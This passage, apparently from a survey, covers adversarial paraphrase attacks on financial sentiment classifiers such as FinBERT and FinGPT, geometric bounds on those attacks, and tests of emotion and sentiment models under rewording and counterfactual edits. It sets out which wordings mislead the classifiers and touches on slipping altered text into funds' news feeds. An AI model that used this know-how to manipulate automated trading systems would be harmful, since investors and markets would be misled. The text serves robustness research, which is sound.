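The two models also failed in different ways. FinGPT mostly switched to neutral, as it did for 35% of its positive labels on the Twitter data and 36% on SEntFiN. Fewer than 11% changed from positive to negative. FinBERT made that change more often, in over 20% of cases on PhraseBank. For a fund that buys on good news and sells on bad, tommijohnsen points out, a change to negative reverses a trade that a change to neutral would only cancel.

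A flip rate counts a change from positive to neutral the same as a change from positive to negative, but a mean error gives the second more weight. The earlier thesis by Can Türetken (2024), *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, reports mean absolute errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If these errors compare the labels before and after the attack, coded as −1, 0 and 1, a change to a neighbouring label counts as 1 and a change between positive and negative counts as 2. On that assumption, if 54% of labels changed, an error of 0.67 would mean that about 13% of all sentences switched between positive and negative.

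### What the paraphrases changed

According to tommijohnsen, the successful paraphrases exploited three weaknesses:

- **Missing direction words.** A sentence can give last year's profit and then this year's, with "reached" in place of "rose to". The reader has to compare the numbers, and the models often failed to.
- **Good news in gloomy words.** FinBERT understood a company that "narrowed" its net loss, but when the loss "fell" or "dropped" it changed its label from positive to negative.
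- **Misleading single words.** FinBERT treated a sales forecast as neutral when sales were expected to "be" between two figures, and as negative when they were expected to "fall" between them.

The loss that "fell" is the clearest failure, since no investor would take it for bad news. The forecast is less clear-cut, because many readers misread "Sales are expected to fall between €950 million and €1 billion" until they reach the range.

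The review's opening example fits this explanation less well. "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" counts as positive, but a model can label "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" neutral. The second version has two direction words, "increased" and "up", but it omits the percentage, so perhaps the model had learned to rely on that. We can't tell from the labels alone which cue the model used.

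Making a model less sensitive would not necessarily stop paraphrases from misleading it, and it could miss real changes in meaning. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that FinBERT also kept its label for over 90% of 317 sentences whose financial meaning had been reversed.

These examples are convincing because a reader can check them. The thousands of others rely on GPT-4o, which writes the paraphrases, helps to rank them and checks their sentiment. If it misses a shift in meaning when it writes a sentence, it may well miss it again when it checks. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026), which used two automatic tools to screen its rewrites, warns that such tools don't fully assess whether negation and content are preserved. Some of the 30% may therefore be correct responses to paraphrases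 that changed the meaning. Estimating how many would require human labels for a random sample of the successful paraphrases.

The same arrangement makes GPT-4o look stable whether or not it is, because a paraphrase is accepted only if GPT-4o judges its sentiment to be the same as the original's. The review suggests replacing FinBERT with a leading general model, which may be good advice, but this experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require searching for paraphrases that mislead the general model and having a different judge check that they keep the original meaning.

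The working paper calls the attack white-box, meaning that it needs access to the inside of the classifier, whereas tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it needs no gradients. "White-box" seems right, since the attack compares the classifier's own vectors. Anyone can download FinBERT and compute these vectors, but outsiders can't normally do this with a fund's private model. The attacker must also get the altered text to the fund. A company's investor relations department writes some of the text that funds use, but an outsider would first have to break into the funds' news feeds, which is why klementoninvesting considers the attack hard to carry out.

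### Two models that measure distance differently

The attack succeeds when one model rates a paraphrase as close to the original and another rates it as far away. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) expresses this difference as a formula.

Two models, a judge and a classifier, each turn a text into a vector. The semantic distance between two texts is the distance between the judge's vectors for them. The attacker may use any paraphrase whose semantic distance from the original is at most a budget η. The question is how far such a paraphrase can move the classifier's vector.

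Calculus could answer this if one could change a text by arbitrarily small amounts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore pretend that one can, close to a given text. They describe a rewording by a list of numbers u = (u₁, u₂, …), each of which says how far the text has moved in one direction of rewording, with u = 0 for the original. For small u,

squared movement of the judge's vector ≈ uᵀBu

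squared movement of the classifier's vector ≈ uᵀAu

If J_M holds the rates at which the classifier's vector changes with u, and J_P holds the corresponding rates for the judge's vector, then A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P.

The attacker wants to make uᵀAu as large as possible while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². The ratio uᵀAu / uᵀBu is the squared movement in the classifier per unit of squared movement in the judge. Its largest value over all directions is λ*, the top generalised eigenvalue of the pair (A, B), which is the largest λ for which some nonzero u satisfies Au = λBu. Moving in the best direction until uᵀBu = η² gives a squared movement of η²λ*, so the classifier's vector can move by at most η√λ*.

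Suppose there are two directions of rewording, with A = diag(4, 1), B equal to the identity matrix and η = 0.1. The attacker maximizes 4u₁² + u₂² subject to u₁² + u₂² ≤ 0.01. The best choice is u = (0.1, 0), which gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and a movement of √0.04 = 0.2. A change of the same size in the second direction, u = (0, 0.1), gives a movement of only 0.1. The formula gives the same maximum, since λ* = 4 and 0.1 × √4 = 0.2.

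Suppose the classifier's vector for the original text lies 0.15 from the boundary between two labels, a distance called the margin. A rewording that moves the vector by 0.2 could then take it across the boundary. If the margin were 0.25, no rewording within the budget could do so.

The possible movement depends as much on the judge as on the classifier. If A stays the same and B is diag(0.25, 1), the judge is half as sensitive to the first direction, λ* is 4 / 0.25 = 16, and the possible movement doubles to 0.4. If B is diag(4, 1), the judge reacts exactly as the classifier does, λ* is 1, and the possible movement shrinks to 0.1.

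If the judge doesn't respond to a direction at all but the classifier does, λ* has no upper limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude this case or add a small constant to B. Even then, a large λ* may mean either that the classifier is reacting to a meaningless change or that the judge is missing an important one. A judge insensitive to "not" would make any classifier that handled "not" correctly look extremely fragile. The formula includes no human judgments of meaning, so a large λ* doesn't show which explanation is right.

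### Why the direction of the readout matters

Moving FinBERT's vector a long way changes the label only if the movement is towards the boundary between labels. The model's last step, its readout, computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. For two labels, this reduces to one score, w·e + b, where e is the vector, w the weights (scaled to length 1) and b a constant. The sign of this score determines the label. If the vector moves at right angles to w, the score doesn't change.

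The largest change in the score within the budget is η√Σ_w, where

Σ_w = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

In the simplified model, a paraphrase can flip the label exactly when η√Σ_w exceeds the margin. If we continue the example with J_M = diag(2, 1), which gives the same A, and B is again the identity, then Σ_w = 4w₁² + w₂².

| Readout w | Σ_w | Largest change in score at η = 0.1 | Flip possible at margin 0.15? | Budget needed for a flip |
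|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.200 | yes | 0.075 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2.5 | 0.158 | just | 0.095 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.100 | no | 0.150 |

All three classifiers have the same λ*, the same margin and the same maximum movement of 0.2. In the last classifier, the movement is parallel to the boundary, so it never reaches it.

The final column is the margin divided by √Σ_w, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the attackability-adjusted margin. Texts with smaller values are more fragile. The measure combines how close a text is to the boundary with how strongly its score responds to rewording, which a flip rate does not distinguish.

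The second of these is the same as local stability. For small changes, the raw score (before softmax) shifts by at most √Σ_w times the judge's distance, so √Σ_w serves as the fixed multiple L near one text. Σ_w cannot exceed λ*, because w is only one of the directions in which the vector might move. So if η√λ* is no larger than the margin, no flip is possible within the simplified model. This guarantee is weaker than the certified bounds that apply to a model's actual inputs.

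### The test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested whether the theory describes a real classifier. They drew 200 sentences from PhraseBank on which the annotators had agreed unanimously, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. They used Sentence-BERT, a small model trained to compare sentences, as the judge. Because FinBERT has three labels, they defined the score as the gap between the correct label and the stronger of the other two.

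They represented rewording as a continuous change in two ways. The first replaces each word with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary and varies the weights in 32 random directions. The second uses actual paraphrases of 185 sentences from Can Türetken and Leippold's attack, with a median of 35 per sentence, and treats the change from the original to each paraphrase as one direction.

Σ_w never exceeded λ*, but a theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the computation worked. The median ratio of λ* to Σ_w is more informative. It was about 112 with blended words and 30 with paraphrases. These are ratios of squared distances, so the farthest FinBERT's vector could move was typically about 11 times the farthest its score could move with blended words, and about 5 times with paraphrases. Most of the movement that rewording can cause in the vector does not affect the label.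 A guarantee based on λ* is therefore nearly useless for FinBERT, because it treats almost every sentence as vulnerable, even at very small budgets.

The adjusted margin did better. The researchers used it to rank sentences by fragility and checked whether FinBERT's label flipped on any paraphrase within the median distance. Given one sentence that flipped and one that didn't, the adjusted margin ranked the flipped one as more fragile 91% of the time. Its rank correlation with the distance to the nearest label-changing paraphrase was 0.58.

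This result is less impressive than it sounds, because in this part of the test Σ_w came from FinBERT's vectors for the same paraphrases whose labels the index predicted. The blended-word version would have been independent of those paraphrases, but the researchers didn't use it here. They also don't report how well the plain margin would have predicted the labels. A sentence near the boundary flips easily whatever its Σ_w, so the margin might account for much of the 91%.

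As a forecast of how many sentences would flip, the theory failed. At the largest budgets it implied that 97% of the sentences were vulnerable according to the paraphrase version, and 76% according to the blended-word version. The actual paraphrases flipped far fewer:

| Paraphrases tried per sentence | Sentences flipped |
|---|---|
| 4, chosen at random | about 11% |
| 25, chosen at random | about 31% |
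| All available | about 39% |

The correlation of 0.58 was computed on 184 sentences, supposedly those for which some paraphrase changed the label, yet the search flipped only 39% of 185. Perhaps the 184 include sentences that never flipped, or perhaps the other flips happened at distances beyond the search's budgets. In the second case, FinBERT is much more fragile than one would infer from the 39% figure.

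The first row also gives a rough estimate of how often an unselected paraphrase changes the label. If at least one of four random paraphrases changes the label for 11% of sentences, a single one must change it for between 3% and 11%, depending on how often the four affect the same sentences. That range includes the 9% that Otmakhova and colleagues found for BERT when they put film-review sentences into the passive. The attack by Can Türetken and Leippold, which selects its paraphrases, changed 30% of FinBERT's labels on PhraseBank. Selection therefore probably accounts for most of those changes, as it did with TextFooler's synonyms.

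### Text that isn't continuous

Part of the gap between 97% and 39% arises because the formula treats rewording as continuous. In the blended-word version, the most damaging change might replace "profit" with a blend of 90% "profit" and 10% "earnings". In the paraphrase version, it might add 0.6 of one paraphrase and subtract 0.4 of another. The formula counts both changes as available to the attacker, although nobody could write either as a sentence.

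The formula also assumes that scores change in proportion to the size of the rewording. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested this with blended words and found that it held up to a budget of about 0.03, beyond which FinBERT's score moved less than predicted. Every real paraphrase in the test was at least about 0.25 from its original, roughly eight times as far, and the formula overstates the effect of rewordings that large. For every sentence, the nearest paraphrase that changed the label was farther away than the adjusted margin implied. The researchers therefore recommend using the index to rank sentences, not to predict the distance at which a label will flip.

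The rest of the difference may come from paraphrases that the search never tried. As with synonym swaps, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of stability unless its candidates cover the possibilities densely. In the experiment, the candidates for a typical sentence left a gap of about 83% of the budget along the direction that mattered most for the label.

The two versions also give different values of Σ_w for the same sentence, because they allow different kinds of rewording. FinBERT therefore has no single L near a given text, even with the judge fixed. Its local stability depends on which rewordings count as possible, and so far these have been either blends that nobody could write or the ones GPT-4o happened to produce.

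## Emotion classifiers when the emotion words are removed

FinBERT's three labels are ordered from negative through neutral to positive. Emotion labels have no such order, and there are usually more of them. GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, has 27 emotions plus neutral, with separate labels for sadness, grief, disappointment and remorse. A light rewording might change an emotion classifier's label for a widower's comment from grief to sadness, while a sentiment classifier would still label the comment negative and so appear stable.

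### What counts as a changed emotion

A changed label may mean less when the list of emotions is longer. For *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), Shu, Joshi and colleagues collected over 33,000 Reddit posts whose writers said how they felt. They blanked out the emotion words and asked language models to restore them. The writers had used 251 different emotion words. One had landed a film role and felt "afraid" of being found out as a beginner. A model that answered "scared" would be marked wrong if the words had to match exactly, so Shu and colleagues also broke each word down into eight basic emotions and compared those.

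Experimenters may also count flips differently when a text has several emotions. If a classifier returns sadness and anger for a text, then only sadness after an edit, one experimenter might count a flip, another might count none because sadness is still there, and a third might count half a flip.

Some label changes are also larger than others. Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, place each emotion in a space of valence, arousal and dominance, and measure a label change by the squared distance between the old and new emotions. They had a small language model rewrite hateful posts in several styles. Humorous rewrites changed 63.4% of the labels and inspirational ones 62.7%, but the average squared distance was larger for the inspirational rewrites (1.40, compared with 1.12). The rewrites were meant to change the tone, so these figures don't measure instability.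 They do show that the share of labels changed and the average distance can rank two kinds of edit differently.

It is less clear how much human readers disagree. *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs* (Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan, 2026) describes the agreement between GoEmotions annotators as robust, but individual labels can still be debatable. *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models* (Sosea and Caragea, 2025) gives an example labelled surprise: "It is so awesome to hear news like yours!" Joy seems at least as good a label, so if a classifier switched from surprise to joy after an edit to this text, it would be hard to call that an error.

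People often convey an emotion without naming it. "Not sure what will happen to me when I get home" expresses fear, but none of its words means fear. A classifier that relies on emotion words can do well on a standard test and still miss the emotion in sentences like this.

### Rephrasing until BERT fails

To see how much classifiers depend on such words, Sosea and Caragea trained BERT on GoEmotions and on CancerEmo, a set of health forum posts labelled with eight emotions. They kept the test texts that BERT labelled correctly (1,745 of 3,067 for GoEmotions and 1,603 of 2,254 for CancerEmo). Five trained students then rewrote each text to make the emotion less explicit without changing the emotion or meaning. After each attempt, the students saw BERT's probability for the correct emotion. If BERT still gave the right label, they tried again, up to four times.

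One post began "Wife left me and I am just broken" and went on to describe a relapse after seven years. BERT gave sadness a probability of 0.78. The first rewrite, "After being clean for 7 years, my wife leaving has caused me to relapse", lowered this to 0.47, and the next two gave 0.42 and 0.48. The fourth described a return to "my old habits" instead of a relapse. The probability of sadness fell to 0.23, and another emotion scored highest. A flip rate would count only the fourth rewrite, although the first caused the largest drop.

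The first rewrite changed BERT's label for 523 of the GoEmotions texts (30%), and the second changed it for another 705. After four rewrites, only 93 texts still had the right label.

The table gives macro F1 scores. For each emotion, F1 combines precision (the share of texts given that label that were labeled correctly) and recall (the share of texts with that emotion that were given the label). The macro score is the average over all emotions, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The prompt for OPT-IML, an open language model from 2022, included examples of texts with their rephrasings, while the prompt for ChatGPT had no examples.

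| Version of the test | BERT, GoEmotions | RoBERTa, GoEmotions | OPT-IML, GoEmotions | ChatGPT, GoEmotions | BERT, CancerEmo | ChatGPT, CancerEmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Translated to German and back | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| After 1 rephrasing | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Up to 2 rephrasings | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
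| Up to 3 rephrasings | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Up to 4 rephrasings | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

BERT's final score of 0.05 is largely a result of the test's design. The students stopped working on a text only when BERT got it wrong or they ran out of attempts, and the test also includes the 1,322 original GoEmotions texts that BERT had already misclassified. This left BERT with 93 correct answers out of 3,067, an accuracy of about 3%. On CancerEmo, it scored below the roughly 0.125 expected from guessing at random among eight emotions. The often-quoted 14-point gain by large language models is the difference between BERT's 0.05 and OPT-IML's 0.19, so it depends on a baseline that the students had reduced almost to zero.

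ChatGPT's decline is better evidence, because the students never saw its answers. The 1,322 unedited texts can't explain the decline, since every version of the test contains them. If F1 roughly tracks accuracy, a fall from 0.63 to 0.17 means a net loss of about 1,400 correct answers among the 1,745 rephrased texts, so most of the rewrites that fooled BERT also fooled ChatGPT. In contrast, most of the TextFooler synonym edits that fooled an LSTM did not fool BERT.

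One explanation is that TextFooler exploited peculiarities of one network, while the students removed cues that every model used. Another is that the rewrites made the emotion harder for anyone to recognize. To check, Sosea and Caragea had outside annotators compare 175 originals from each dataset with their rephrasings and judge whether the meaning and emotion were the same. Agreement between these annotators and the students was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But alpha doesn't measure the share of rewrites that kept the emotion. Also, someone who has just read "I am just broken" will find sadness in the rewrite more easily than someone who hasn't. A stronger check would be to have new readers label the rewrites without seeing the originals, as Otmakhova and colleagues did for their edited film reviews.

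The students also did more than remove emotion words. By the fourth attempt, there was an average of about one emotion word for every three texts, but many texts contained words that suggested the wrong emotion. Sosea and Caragea give the example "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline", which expresses anger. A model may therefore fail this test because it misses sarcasm, rather than because it relies on words like "angry".

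The back-translated texts are a useful comparison because nobody selected them for causing BERT to make errors. They lowered its score by only 4 points on GoEmotions and 2 on CancerEmo, and they kept many of the original emotion words. An ordinary paraphrase is probably closer to the back-translated texts than to the fourth rewrite.

### Stories without emotion words

Writing texts without emotion words from the start avoids selecting against BERT. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) presents 192 such short stories, all by one clinical psychologist. Each has a neutral twin with the same people and objects. In a story about rage, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawals. In its twin, the fund has grown by 4% and the father updates a spreadsheet.

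Keeman ran a small classifier, fine-tuned on GoEmotions, on both sets. The average probability it assigned to a text being emotional at all was 0.44 for the emotional stories and 0.24 for their twins. But it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5% of separate texts that contained emotion words.

Guessing among the classifier's seven categories would give 14.3%, so 5.2% looks worse than chance. If one of the seven is neutral, which the 0.44 suggests, the classifier gave neutral an average probability of 0.56 on the stories and must often have chosen it. The stories also cover emotions such as admiration and vigilance, which don't fit well into a list of seven categories. The texts with emotion words came from different writers, so the missing words may not explain the whole gap.

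In earlier work, Keeman trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on six Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Removing emotion words lowered the probes' accuracy at telling eight emotions apart by only 1% to 7%, and by less in larger models. Stories without emotion words are therefore unlikely to be too vague to classify. But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use in its answers, so these models might still name the wrong emotion if asked.

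### Rewriting GoEmotions with GPT-4o

Bezobrazova and colleagues tested a rewrite that tends to add emotion words. They asked GPT-4o to simplify 4,947 GoEmotions comments for people with learning disabilities, and told it to keep the emotion without softening or exaggerating it and to make feelings clear. A classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions then labelled both versions, using six emotions plus neutral.

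The label changed for 27.5% of the comments. Labels were most stable for joy and surprise, and less so for anger, disgust and neutral. The classifier matched the human labels for about 71% of original comments but only 59% of simplified ones. This 12-point drop is much smaller than the share of labels that changed, partly because a classifier with seven labels can switch from one wrong label to another.

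Some of the flips clearly happened because GPT-4o changed the meaning of the text. It turned "It's how the government treats them" into "The government treats them badly", and the classifier changed its label from neutral to sadness. It rewrote a sarcastic comment about a "fucking hot take" as praise for a "great funny post", and the label changed from anger to joy. Both new labels fit the rewritten texts. GPT-4o also removed most of the swearing, and the number of texts with swear words or other sensitive terms fell from 314 to 31 after simplification.

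Bezobrazova and colleagues assume that the classifier's errors affect both versions similarly, which would make a changed label a conservative sign of a real change in emotion. That assumption seems too generous, because the classifier might also react to the hashtags GPT-4o added to nearly 14% of the comments. The 27.5% therefore reflects both the classifier's instability and changes in the texts. These changes also add to the doubts about the GPT-4o paraphrases in the attack on FinBERT.

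### The same emotion at a different strength

GPT-4o rewrote "[NAME] is pretty fucking scary" as "[NAME] is really scary". The emotion is still fear, but some readers would find the second sentence milder.

The best human data on such changes come from translation, which, like paraphrase, should keep the meaning while replacing the words. In *Crowd-Based Evaluation of Emotion Intensity Preservation in Spanish–Basque Tweet Machine Translation*, Aranberri (2026) had 19 young Spanish speakers write tweets in reaction to news stories. Three systems, including ChatGPT, translated the tweets into Basque. Volunteers, most of them native Basque speakers, then rated the emotional intensity of each tweet and its translation from 1 to 5.

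Across 334 tweets, average intensity fell from 3.61 in Spanish to 2.80 in Basque, and the three systems hardly differed. Tweets rated 1 or 2 stayed about the same, those rated 3 lost about half a point, and those rated 4 or 5 lost between 1 and 1.3 points. Some of the loss came from poor translation, since intensity was better preserved in translations that volunteers judged accurate and fluent, with correlations of about 0.5. But intensity also fell in some reasonably accurate translations.

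The steeper loss for intense tweets is less certain than the average loss. Most translations had one rater, and a tweet that gets a 5 partly by chance will tend to get a lower rating next time, regardless of the translation. A tweet rated 1 can't fall. Both effects would produce a steeper loss at the top of the scale, though not an overall drop of 0.81. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) provides some independent support for the steeper loss. It found that machine and human translations of fiction differ in emotion mainly at emotional peaks.

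Aranberri then had a language model retranslate 86 intense tweets whose translations had scored 3 or less, using better prompts. With the best prompt, the average loss fell from 1.85 points to 1.11. Some improvement was likely even without better prompts, because Aranberri chose tweets whose first translations had scored badly. In *Beyond Semantics* (2026), telling small language models to preserve emotion made almost no difference to texts translated into another language and back. One of those models also introduced an emotion by mistaking the Polish noun "sad" (orchard) for the English adjective.

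Rewriting within one language can also change the strength of an emotion:

- Troiano, Klinger and Padó (2020), in *Lost in Back-Translation*, found that back-translation partly loses emotions, and that changes of modality (such as "must" becoming "might") can tone them down or amplify them.
- *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a personal story in which a language model kept the words "absolutely broken" but turned a breathless run-on sentence into calm reflection.
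- In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models made essays more emotional, with 37% to 54% more positive wording, while human edits typically changed the wording for any emotion by less than 5%.

So a paraphrase can probably keep the category of an emotion but make it stronger or weaker. Aranberri's volunteers didn't name the emotions, so we can't tell from their ratings how often the category stayed the same. But the drop in intensity matters for any test of graded scores. The drop was 0.81, a fifth of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. If the volunteers' ratings are right, a perfect intensity scorer's scores would shift by an average of at least a fifth of the scale on these translations.

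### Valence and arousal scores

There seems to be very little research on how valence, arousal or intensity scores respond to paraphrases that people have checked. The closest large experiment is still the 2018 study, which measured how swapping names changed intensity scores. Recent work mostly compares scores with human ratings of a single version of each text.

That work does suggest that current models use much more than individual emotion words. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-sol with human readers on how emotion rises and falls over a text. The median correlation was 0.73 for valence and 0.61 for arousal. A dictionary of word ratings reached only about 0.25 on each, although it covered 97.8% of the segments. But GPT-5.6-sol's scores were further from the readers' in absolute terms than those of a simple baseline that combined the dictionary with position in the text, with an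 average valence error of 1.29 compared with 0.71 for the baseline.

*PAIR* (2026) tested a conversational system against people's reports of their own feelings. The system's average error for valence was 1.20, compared with 1.68 for a dictionary-based method. Its arousal estimates were less accurate than its valence estimates. Fourteen participants described cases in which the system inferred feelings or their causes without explicit emotion words.

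Arousal may depend more on context than valence does. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) tried to recover human ratings of single words from a language model's internal representations, and the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. If arousal does depend more on context, swapping one word for a near-synonym might disturb valence scores more, while reordering or splitting sentences might disturb arousal scores more. Testing this would require human ratings of both versions of each text, since a breathless sentence and a calm revision of it should not get the same arousal score. If readers' ratings fell by 0.8 and a model's score fell by 0.3, the model's score would have fallen by 0.5 too little.

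## Small edits that should change the answer

A score that moves too little after an edit is as wrong as one that moves too much. A program that returns 0.5 for every text, for example, is perfectly stable but useless. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) name the two kinds of error. A model is fickle when an edit changes its label but not the correct one, and obstinate when an edit changes the correct label but not the model's. Synonym swaps and paraphrases test for fickle errors. Testing for obstinate errors requires edits that are just as small but change the correct label.

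### Film reviews reversed by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. Each revision had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each review. After checking the revisions by hand, the researchers had 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, and they set aside 488 pairs for testing.

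*SALAD* (2025) reprints one of the shortest reviews, which calls a film "Long, boring, blasphemous" and adds, "Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The worker replaced "boring, blasphemous" with "fascinating, soulful", and "glad" with "sad". "Sad" is a negative word, but here it makes the review more positive because the viewer is now sorry the film is over. Other workers put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

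The table shows the accuracy of five classifiers trained on 1,707 unedited reviews. The last column gives the accuracy each would have on the revised reviews if it ignored the edits. Every revision reverses the correct label, so such a classifier would be right about a revision exactly when it was wrong about the original.

| Classifier | Originals | Revisions | Revisions, if it ignored every edit |
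|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (weighs single words) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| Naive Bayes (weighs single words) | 74.9% | 47.3% | 25.1% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 20.7% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 18.1% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 12.6% |

Even the word-weighing classifiers changed their answers for many of the edited reviews, and BERT did so for most of them. The word-weighing classifiers failed on the others partly because they had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. The workers left such words unchanged, so "horror" still pushed the classifiers towards a negative label when the revised review praised the film.

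In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that experts make the edits. Three researchers reversed the sentiment of the same 488 test reviews, plus 100 others, in about 70 hours. They didn't check their edits against a model, to avoid tailoring them to its weaknesses. In one review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick by the end" to "quite happy by the end".

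BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited versions. People who had not written the edits scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample, so the edited reviews were no harder to understand. BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. Together, these figures imply that it got both wrong in practically none, so in nearly all of the remaining 22% it gave both versions the same label.

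The experts' edits were harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits. With 19,000 training reviews, the BERT model of Kaushik and colleagues scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the crowd's revisions, about half the drop on the experts' edits. The crowd workers may have been blunter, since the words they most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "good" and "best". *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) criticizes minimal edits in general as simplistic. The size of the drop also depends on the model's training. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT scored 92.2% on the originals and 89.8% on the edited reviews in the experts' set, with the training setting that did best on the edited reviews.

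These results are out of date, and published accuracies for current language models on either set are hard to find. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used language models to write the edits instead. Classifiers often scored higher on GPT-4o's edited reviews than on the originals, which suggests that the edits were too obvious. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from FLUKE, where adding a negation changed whether GPT-5 was right for about one sentence in six. A high score on the two older sets would prove little today, because both have been public for more than six years and a model may have seen them in training.

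### Tests of direction

Reversing reviews by hand is slow, and it tests only labels. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a cheaper method, CheckList, which includes directional tests. These are metamorphic relations that say which way a score may move. If someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, for example, the tweet should not become more positive:

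f(tweet + negative phrase) ≤ f(tweet) + 0.1

Here f is the score, where higher values are more positive, and 0.1 is a tolerance for small fluctuations. The tweets don't need labels because the test only compares two scores. CheckList also includes invariance tests, in which an edit such as a typing error should leave the prediction unchanged, and tests on short invented sentences with known labels.

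In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on three commercial services and on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the Stanford film-review sentences. The table shows how often each failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a positive phrase: score must not fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a negative phrase: score must not rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
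| "The food is not poor": positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't": positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great": negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

Google's score rose by more than 0.1 after about a third of the added insults. Swapping two neighbouring letters made Google's classifier fail only 10.2% of the time. BERT did badly on the last two rows, although it correctly labelled 91.5% of the film-review sentences with a negation, presumably because those sentences contained other clues to the sentiment.

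The program that always returns 0.5 would do better on the tests in this table than any of the five systems. Its score never changes, so it passes both directional tests. If 0.5 counts as neutral, it also passes the tests in the next two rows and fails only the last. A directional test would fail this program only if it required a minimum change, such as a fall of at least 0.1 after an insult, except where the score is already near the bottom of the scale. The size of that minimum should depend on how much human readers' ratings change.

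### "Good", "very good", "not good" and "not very good"

*The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) collected human sentiment scores for 3,207 words and short phrases. Annotators saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score, from −1 to 1, is the share of times they picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative.

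"Good" scored 0.556. Putting "not" before a positive word lowered its score by 0.959 on average, and "not very" lowered it by 0.961. Degree adverbs, such as "very" and "fairly", changed the scores of positive words by an average of only 0.20, upwards or downwards. If we apply these averages to "good" and assume that "very" raises the score, we get rough estimates for all four phrases:

- very good: 0.76
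- good: 0.56
- not good: −0.40
- not very good: −0.41

A graded score should therefore put "very good" above "good", and "good" well above the two negated phrases. The order of "not good" and "not very good" is less clear. Taken literally, "not very good" could describe something fairly good, but people often use it as a polite way to call something bad. The scoring rule in *Using valence and arousal scoring in speech to detect depressive symptoms* treats "not very" as a softened negation, but the averages above differ by only 0.002, and the smallest difference that Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators could reliably perceive was 0.069. A fair test would leave this pair unordered unless readers had rated both phrases in context.

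"Not good" should also score above "bad". In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) had 78 people rate phrases such as "really not good" on a scale between two opposites. "Not" moved the ratings towards the opposite adjective but never all the way. Ratings of negated phrases also varied more, so a test should allow a wider tolerance for them.

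Edit distance hides nearly all of this structure, as the estimates show when we compare the phrases in pairs:

| Pair | Words changed | Estimated difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| not good / not very good | 1 | 0.00 |
| good / very good | 1 | 0.20 |
| good / not good | 1 | 0.96 |
| very good / not good | 1 | 1.16 |
| very good / not very good | 1 | 1.16 |
| good / not very good | 2 | 0.96 |

Five of the six pairs differ by one word, but the correct change in score ranges from zero to more than half the scale. A classifier that treated all one-word edits the same way would be wrong about most of them.

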